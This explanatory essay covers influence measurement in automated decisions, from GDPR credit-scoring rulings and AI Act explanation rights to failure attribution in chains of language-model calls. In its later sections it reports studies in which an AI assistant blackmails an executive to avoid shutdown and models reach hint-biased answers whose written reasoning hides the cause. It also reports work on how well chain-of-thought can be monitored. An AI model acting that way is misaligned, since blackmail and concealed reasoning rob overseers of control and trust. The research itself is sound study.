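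Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract with the person.

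The judges considered three conditions. They held that the term "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. The effect on OQ was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

They were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to give OQ "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The bank might have to, but it generally doesn't have that information.

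Because the score counts as a decision, SCHUFA may calculate it only under one of the exceptions in Article 22. These cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The CJEU left the German court to check whether German law validly authorised the scoring.

### "Draws strongly" as a measure of influence

One could try to measure how far the bank "draws strongly" on the score by using the score's average QII, which is the chance that replacing it with a random person's score would change the bank's decision.

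The finding about refusals "in almost all cases" is only an association. A bank that ignored the score could still refuse nearly everyone with a low one, if nearly all those people also had low incomes. The phrase "draws strongly" suggests that the bank has to use the score, so intervening on the score seems closer to the legal test than measuring a correlation. But the judges didn't require an intervention. They relied on the referring court's description of how banks behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

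Even if everyone agreed to use QII, they would still have to choose which people to test and where the replacement scores come from. In an invented example, 10% of applicants have a score below the bank's minimum and 80% have enough income, independently of their score. The bank approves those who meet both requirements. Here is the chance that a new score changes the decision:

| People tested | Replacement score | Influence of the score |
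|---|---|---|
| All applicants | Random applicant's | 0.14 |
| Refused applicants | Random applicant's | 0.26 |
| Applicants with a low score | Random applicant's | 0.72 |
| Applicants with a low score | One above the minimum | 0.8 |
| Approved applicants | One below the minimum | 1 |

A low score always leads to refusal at this bank, but the average over all applicants is only 0.14 because low scores are rare. The last row most closely matches the German court's finding. For someone like OQ, the row above it is more useful, since it gives the chance that a better score would have got her the loan.

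QII also can't determine the threshold for "strongly." The judgment contains no number, and whether 0.5 or 0.9 is enough depends on how much protection people should have.

A scoring company may sell the same score to one bank that follows it almost blindly and another that uses it only to break ties. Under the ruling's wording, the score is a decision in the first case and perhaps not in the second, so the company can't work out its own legal duties without knowing how its customers use the score.

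QII would be good at exposing a token human review. If a bank has an employee sign every refusal, but the employee always follows the score, the score has as much influence as it would without the employee. Measuring this is harder than testing a program, though, because an auditor can't give the employee the same case with a different score and be sure that nothing else has changed.

### What the scoring company has to explain

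The second European case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that result, the agency said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score indicating that her credit standing was very good.

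Saying that a score weights its inputs equally is a poor explanation, even when it is true, because an input that is nearly the same for everyone has hardly any influence on who gets a low score, whatever its weight.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that CK could check the explanation against other cases.

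In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result.

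That suggestion resembles a unary QII for one person with a chosen replacement value. Influences averaged over the population wouldn't satisfy it, because CK couldn't learn from them what would have changed her own result.

The agency's explanation depends on whether it has to cover CK's score or the phone company's decision. Suppose the phone company requires a score of 600, CK has 540, and a different address would have given her 570. Her address affected her score but not whether she got the contract. The agency can calculate the effect on the score by itself, but it needs to know the phone company's cutoff to calculate the effect on the contract. The judgment gives "a credit profile" as an example of a result, so the agency's duty seems to cover the influence of CK's data on the score, though she would presumably rather know about the influence on the contract.

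The CJEU ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law can't rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake. A court can therefore examine how a scoring system works without making those details public.

### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

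Article 22 of the GDPR covers solely automated decisions, while Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make with the help of an AI system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, anyone subject to such a decision can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the decision's main elements. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must provide these explanations.

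The right has several conditions:

- The system must be a high-risk one listed in Annex III, which includes systems for judging creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. Systems for critical infrastructure are excluded.
- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, and other laws can restrict it.

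A deployer could say that the AI made a recommendation and an employee made the decision. This describes the system's role, but the applicant still doesn't know whether the employee ever disagrees with the recommendations. Measuring how much the recommendation influences the decision would be more informative, although Article 86 doesn't require this. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

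Formally, the right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, which now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. But Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amended timetable reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113* doesn't postpone that chapter.

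But FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that the postponed rules include the ones that classify systems as high-risk. Until December 2027, a deployer can therefore argue that no system is legally "high-risk" and that Article 86 has nothing to apply to. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists the systems and that legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to. The deployer's argument seems stronger to me, because Article 86 requires a system to be high-risk as well as listed. An applicant who needs an explanation before December 2027 would do better to rely on the GDPR if the decision was automated.

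Under the AI Act, a provider can exempt an Annex III system that performs one of a few limited tasks, such as preparing for someone else's assessment. The system must also pose no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, notes that providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify, though they may know little about how customers use them. Credit scoring systems don't qualify because the exemption excludes systems that profile people.

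Kowalski also describes draft guidelines from the European Commission that treat several AI systems as a single system when classifying risk, if their joint outputs influence a decision about someone. A company therefore couldn't avoid the rules by splitting a hiring system into small parts that each seem harmless.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law puts the main duty to explain a credit refusal on the lender. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a refused applicant is entitled to the specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons and treats some answers as insufficient, including that the applicant didn't reach the qualifying score on the lender's credit scoring system.

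"Low credit score" isn't an adequate reason when the lender did the scoring. The wording is less direct about scores from another company, but the lender still has to give specific reasons, and the applicant can't tell from a low score which facts counted against them.

The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons when a system adds up points. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. These methods can disagree, as an invented applicant with 40 points and a pass mark of 55 illustrates:

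| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 24 | 38 |
| Credit history | 20 | 32 | 34 |

The first method ranks credit history first, with a shortfall of 12 points compared with 4 for income, while the second ranks income first, with 18 points compared with 14 for credit history. In a system that adds up points, each shortfall equals the size of the factor's QII on the applicant's score when replacement values come from the chosen comparison group. American lenders have therefore long had to choose a comparison group, which is one of the choices behind every influence report, and the regulation leaves that choice to them.

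The commentary has a rule for decisions made in stages. If an applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons given for the refusal must come from the factors in the score. If the applicant passes and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment. If the score falls in a grey area and the officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both stages. This is a sensible way to find the stage that blocked an applicant, but it doesn't measure how much each stage influenced the decision.

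The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that refuses someone partly because of a credit score to disclose the score and up to four "key factors" that lowered it, in order of their effect. The number of recent credit enquiries can be a fifth. The lender must also say that the credit reporting agency didn't make the decision and can't explain the reasons for it. SCHUFA's similar defence failed in Europe.

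Key factors describe what influenced the score, which may have little to do with the refusal. A lender might refuse an applicant with an excellent score because her income is too low for the loan she wants. The largest key factor could be a recently opened account that lowered her score by a few points, but closing that account wouldn't get her the loan. Under the commentary on Regulation B, listing the key factors therefore doesn't satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal.

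Federal guidance has been less stable than these rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, published circulars in 2022 and 2023 saying that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents on various subjects. The changes it proposed to Regulation B that November dealt with discrimination and related matters, not the reasons lenders must give for a refusal. Withdrawing a circular doesn't change the regulation, so a withdrawal doesn't allow lenders to start giving "low credit score" as a reason.

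### Experiments that hide the score

When a person makes the final decision, researchers can measure the influence of a score by showing it in some cases and hiding it in others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of this kind in a Wisconsin court. The score was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses an arrested person's age and criminal history to predict whether they will miss court or commit another crime if released. The judge received the assessment in randomly selected cases before deciding whether to require cash bail, and decided the other cases without it.

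In an early analysis of 1,891 cases, providing the assessment made little overall difference to the judge's decisions. It may have led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men it rated as risky, but the researchers called the evidence only suggestive. A trial of this size cannot easily rule out a moderate overall effect. If the groups with and without the assessment were equally large and a quarter of people had to pay cash bail, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about four percentage points.

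A small overall difference also doesn't mean that the score changed few decisions, because stricter decisions in some cases can offset more lenient ones in others. Let $p_1$ be the share of people who have to pay bail when the judge sees the score, and $p_0$ the share when the judge doesn't. If the two shares add up to no more than 1, the proportion of decisions that seeing the score would change must satisfy

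$$|p_1-p_0|\le P(\text{decision changes})\le p_1+p_0.$$

If both shares are 25%, the score could have changed anywhere from none of the decisions to half of them. The trial's overall rates can't narrow this range, because the judge decides each case only once.

Comparing people with similar scores gives a better lower limit. In an invented court, a third of defendants have a high risk score:

| Risk score | Share of defendants | Bail required, score hidden | Bail required, score shown |
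|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1/3 | 40% | 50% |
| Low | 2/3 | 15% | 10% |
| All | 1 | 23.3% | 23.3% |

The overall rate stays the same, but the score must have changed the decision for at least 10% of high-risk defendants and 5% of low-risk ones, which is 6.7% of all defendants.

A score can change decisions without improving them. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, used data from the Wisconsin trial and found that the assessment didn't make the judge's bail decisions more accurate. Results differ between settings, though. Grimon and Mills ran a trial that randomly gave child protection workers in the United States access to a risk score when deciding which reports to investigate. Fewer children went to hospital with injuries when the workers had the score.

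These trials measure something slightly different from QII, because they withhold the score instead of replacing it with another person's. A judge without the assessment can still read the defendant's criminal record and may reach the same conclusion, so hiding the score could have little effect even if a false score would have a large one. A judge who has seen many assessments may also learn to guess them, which would make the two groups of cases more alike. Researchers could show people random scores in made-up cases, but doing so in a real court would be indefensible.

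The trials also measure the influence of an intermediate output, not of the original inputs. The Wisconsin judge could learn a defendant's age from the file as well as through the assessment. Hiding the assessment blocks only one route, so the effect of hiding it doesn't measure how much age influences bail. An analyst also can't multiply the influence of age on the score by the influence of the score on the judge, because the product rule holds only if age affects the decision solely through the score. To find the total influence of age, researchers would have to change it in both the file and the assessment, then see whether the judge decided differently.

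## Chains of language-model calls

The Wisconsin researchers could only compare groups of cases because a judge decides each case only once. A language model is much easier to test because researchers can run it on the same case a hundred times, but its decisions may differ even when the case hasn't changed.

Many automated decisions now involve several calls to language models. Suppose a company uses these models to decide whom to interview. A search tool first retrieves the job description and the hiring policy from the company's files. One model call summarises the applicant's CV. In another, the model selects a tool to look up the applicant's professional licence in a register. A final call takes these results as input and writes a recommendation. Developers call a model that selects its own next action, as in the licence check, an agent.

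### Inputs, redraws and stages made of text

| | Classifier that reads a fixed record | Chain of language-model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A field, such as age | A passage of text, such as a CV, a retrieved document, a tool's result or an earlier sentence |
| Redraw | The same field copied from a random person | The passage deleted, rewritten by hand, or generated again by the model |
| Stage | A rule with a fixed place in the order | A search, model call or tool call, which may happen in one run but not in the next |

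The redraw is the hardest of these to carry over from QII, because a sentence copied from another applicant's assessment may make no sense in this one. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes methods that neutralise a step, rerun everything after it and measure how much worse the result gets. Having the model write the step again keeps the text natural, but the new text depends on what came before it, whereas QII's replacement values are independent of the rest of the record. If the model writes practically the same sentence every time, redrawing it won't change the answer, even if the answer depends entirely on that sentence.

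A model can respond differently to the same passage depending on its apparent source. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment that presented identical wrong claims to models either as their own earlier reasoning or as coming from a user, a tool or memory. Changing the source raised the rate at which models explicitly corrected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. An analyst who copies a passage into a different place in the prompt may therefore also change its apparent source.

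### Comparing distributions of answers

Suppose the company's system recommends an interview for one applicant in 60% of runs. An analyst replaces the licence record, and the rate stays at 60%. Replacing the CV summary instead raises it to 90%.

| Replaced text | Interview rate before | Interview rate after | Chance that one run before and one after disagree | Distance between distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
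| Licence record | 60% | 60% | 0.48 | 0 |
| CV summary | 60% | 90% | 0.42 | 0.3 |

An analyst who ran the system once before and once after each change, and counted changed decisions, would conclude that the licence record has more influence. In fact it has none. The last column avoids this mistake by comparing how often each answer occurs. It uses the total variation distance,

$$d(P,P')=\frac12\sum_y |P(y)-P'(y)|,$$

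where $P(y)$ and $P'(y)$ are the probabilities of answer $y$ before and after the change. With two possible answers, this is just the difference between the rates. If the system can also refer an applicant to a human, the distance detects a shift from "reject" to "refer", which the interview rate would miss.

The upper limit on end-to-end influence still holds with this distance, because one can switch the stages to the new input one at a time and add up the distances. But the limit is rarely useful for text. A small change to a CV can alter the wording of every summary, which brings the first stage's influence close to its maximum of 1 even if the meaning stays the same.

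Comparing distributions takes many runs. With 100 runs before a change and 100 after it, the difference between two rates near 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The alternative is to hold the randomness fixed. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) records the random numbers a model used to choose its words, edits the prompt, and replays the model with the same numbers. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that keeping the randomness fixed is hard once the two texts diverge, and that models hosted by other companies can give different outputs even at settings meant to make them repeatable.

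Restoring the rest of the system can also go wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved an agent environment at 24 points and restored copies from each. To isolate the environment, they had a fixed program choose the actions instead of a model and made some tool calls fail at random. The copies departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when 5% of calls failed, and in 20 cases when 20% failed. The copies always agreed with each other, so comparing only the copies wouldn't have revealed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had forgotten to save the position in the sequence of random numbers, and once they saved it, all 24 cases matched the original run. None of the differences changed the final grade, because the program could retry failed calls.

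### Resampling a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) treat each sentence of this reasoning as a step and measure its influence on the answer. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

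For each sentence $S$, they had the model continue 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence in its place. They kept only those replacements whose meaning was different. The sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers,

$$\sum_y P'(y)\ln\frac{P'(y)}{P(y)},$$

where $P$ is the distribution with $S$ and $P'$ the distribution with a replacement. It is zero if the distributions are the same and grows as they move apart, but it doesn't show whether the sentence helped.

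Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than those that recalled facts or did calculations. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits, which is wrong because the first bit is a zero. In the thirteenth sentence it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the model's chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. When Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model and forced it to answer at once, this sentence appeared unimportant, because its effect came entirely through the calculations that followed.

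They also measured the influence of each sentence on every later one. Resampling a sentence captures its total effect, including effects through the sentences in between. Blocking the model's attention to a sentence is meant to isolate its direct effect, much as stage influence does. The two measures had an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, and blocking attention puts the model in an unnatural situation, but the correlation would also be low if much of the influence is indirect.

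Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't formally examine error correction. A follow-up paper, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), found that models often return to an idea after someone removes it. The researchers tested this in a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and sometimes blackmails him. By the original measure, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. When the researchers kept resampling until the removed idea stayed out of the reasoning, plans stood out as influential, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect. Resampling a step once can therefore understate its influence, because later steps may restore what it contributed.

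They also compared ways of inserting a new sentence, such as one expressing doubt about the plan. Handwritten sentences had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. Critics of QII worry that unrealistic records distort its results, and in this experiment unrealistic text made influence look smaller than it was.

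### Finding the step that caused a failure

When a team of agents fails at a task, its developers want to know which agent to fix. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether a language model can identify the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Experts chose the correct answers by reading the logs.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on 184 of these failures. Some came from a hand-designed team of agents, and others from teams assembled by an algorithm.

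| Method | Correct step, hand-designed team | Correct step, algorithm-built teams | Correct agent, hand-designed team | Correct agent, algorithm-built teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 4.2% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 29.1% |
| Model reads the whole log at once | 5.2% | 15.9% | 48.3% | 59.5% |
| Liao and colleagues | 32.8% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 66.7% |

The method traces which later steps used information from an earlier one, and separates errors that a later step corrected from those it passed on. It also checks for agents stuck in a loop. Without the tracing, accuracy in identifying the step where the error began fell to 1.7% and 13.5%. This suggests that following an error through the chain helps greatly in finding its origin, although even the full method is wrong at least half the time.

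The benchmark's definition assumes that correcting a single step is enough to fix the result. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) notes that complex failures often come from several errors that compound. If two independent errors would each ruin the result, correcting only one doesn't help, so no step counts as decisive. Unary QII has the same limitation for the applicant who is both young and poor, because changing only age or only income doesn't change the decision.

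A more basic problem is that experts who only read a log can't check what would have happened otherwise. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that labels made this way can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. In their example from a safety benchmark, 84.9% of successful attacks on agents arrived through the response of an outside service, but 84.6% of the test cases used that route, so the high share doesn't show that such responses are more dangerous than other routes.

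Newer work therefore reruns the agents. *AgenTracer* labels failures by replaying them with corrections and by planting faults in successful runs. A small model trained on these labels beat much larger ones on Who&When by up to 18%. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying part of a successful run and then injecting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps an error only if it turns success into failure. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it excludes errors that later steps correct, so the benchmark can't be used to measure how often such corrections happen.

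Some methods still predict counterfactual outcomes instead of observing them. Liao and colleagues use a language model to judge whether a correction would have worked. *CausalFlow* (2026) reruns mathematics and coding tasks but relies on a model's prediction for web browsing.

Shah describes how rerunning an agent can also give misleading results. Suppose an agent makes a harmless choice at step 1 and a crucial one at step 5, which it gets wrong half the time. An analyst takes a failed run, redraws step 1 and lets the agent continue. Half of the new runs succeed, but only because the agent got another try at step 5. Step 1 therefore appears to have an influence of 0.5, although it has none.

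*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) solves this with a placebo. The method restores a failed run to the moment before a chosen step, changes the action there, and lets the agent continue five times. As the placebo, it does the same with the original action, then subtracts that success rate. The agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock in a simulated back office. For each of 62 failures, 13 language models each read the whole run and proposed one changed action. The best model's proposals raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, though the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them reliably.

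The failed runs averaged 66 steps, so a single well-chosen action can often rescue even a long chain. However, Canale and Soulis left out runs that failed by reaching the step limit, and an action that rescues a run doesn't necessarily correct the original error.

Errors accumulated more clearly in ChainSWE, a benchmark that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, in which coding agents fix several bugs in the same software. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each started from a correct version of the code, but only 36.5% when they started from the code that earlier fixes had produced.

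### Dividing credit among agents and documents

Shah uses the Shapley value for failures that need two errors. In one synthetic test, a run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong, and a third step is irrelevant. Redrawing all the steps would have prevented the failure with probability 0.91, which implies that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time. Redrawing either one alone would have prevented it with probability 0.7, so their separate effects add up to 1.4, more than the 0.91 from redrawing everything. The exact Shapley value is 0.455 for each of the two steps. Shah's sampling method gave 0.44 and 0.45, with almost nothing for the third step. Shah tested the method only on artificial cases like this one.

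*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes dividing a whole system's score among its agents in the same way, so an agent that worsens the result gets a negative share. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) cautions that the shares are hard to measure directly in long tasks, because the benefit of an agent's contribution may appear only much later.

*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide credit among the retrieved documents that a model reads before it answers. An exact calculation is feasible only for a few documents, since 5 documents have 32 possible subsets and 20 have more than a million. According to the paper, treating documents as independent is also unrealistic, because documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap. If two documents contain the same fact, deleting one has no effect, but the Shapley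 value gives each half the credit.

Deleting a document from the model's prompt measures its influence on the last stage. Deleting it from the company's files measures its end-to-end influence, because the search tool runs again and can retrieve the next-best document instead. If that document contains the same fact, the original can have a large influence on the last stage but none end to end.

### Scoring every step

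Anupam Datta and Shayak Sen, who co-wrote the QII paper, now work on tools for evaluating language-model applications. Their company TruEra, whose team later joined Snowflake, developed TruLens, an open-source tool that records each step of an application and scores it. When an application answers questions from retrieved documents, TruLens can have a language model judge whether the documents are relevant to the question and whether they support the answer. A low score indicates which step to examine.

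Datta and Sen also co-wrote *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a framework for evaluating agents. GPA stands for goal, plan and action. Separate language-model judges check, for example, whether the plan was good, whether the agent followed it, and whether it used its tools correctly. The argument for judging steps is that a score for the final answer gives developers little idea of what to fix, and that a correct answer can hide an unsafe or invalid action.

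Experts had marked 281 errors in 59 recorded runs. The specialised judges together found 95% of these errors and located 86%. A single judge that looked for every kind of error found 55% and located 49%, even with a description of the system. Part of the advantage may come from having more judges, since each gets another chance to flag an error. The specialised judges also raised many flags that didn't match a marked error. These made up about half of the flags from the judge that checked whether agents followed their plans, and 12% of those from the judge that checked tool use. Jia and colleagues say that some of these were real errors that the experts had missed.

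The experiment compared two ways of judging steps, so it doesn't show how much step scores add to a judgement of the final answer. Some practical evidence suggests that step scores help. On 17 runs of Snowflake's own data-analysis agent, the judges found recurring errors that led the company to improve the agent's design.

These scores don't measure influence, because the judges evaluate a finished run without changing any of its steps. If an agent searches twice for the same fact, a judge may correctly mark this as inefficient, but the second search may not have affected the answer. To find out whether it did, a developer would have to remove that search and run the agent again. TruLens and GPA can narrow down which steps to test this way.

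### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

The main limit of working with text is that a model's written reasoning may not be the computation that produced its answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a statement that a professor thinks the answer is B. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they selected a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied this reasoning into a prompt without the hint, adding one sentence at a time, and had the model finish it 100 times from each point.

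The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. The word "wait", which often signals that a model is about to reconsider, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint, which was one sign of the bias. The gradual increase is some of the clearest evidence that influence can accumulate across steps. It also means that someone checking the reasoning for a false statement or a mention of the professor might find neither.

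In the same study, a model decided whether to interview applicants for an IT job, using identical CVs under names that suggested different genders and ethnicities. Sentences that appeared more often in the model's reasoning for Black women than for white men tended to raise the chance of an interview, although the correlation was weak (0.25). In a statistical model, differences in the content of the reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in decisions between these two groups. That figure is based on associations, not interventions, and the result was significant for only five of the eight CVs.

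*Project Ariadne* (2026) tests written reasoning more directly by replacing a step with one that contradicts it and rerunning the agent. If the answer stays the same, the step may have been irrelevant, or the agent may have noticed the contradiction and corrected it, as models did with some of the handwritten sentences in the blackmail experiment.

Reading a model's reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that the ability to reason without writing the reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. If a model writes no reasoning, an auditor can still change the name on a CV and compare the final decisions over many runs, but can't see from the text where in the process the name made a difference.
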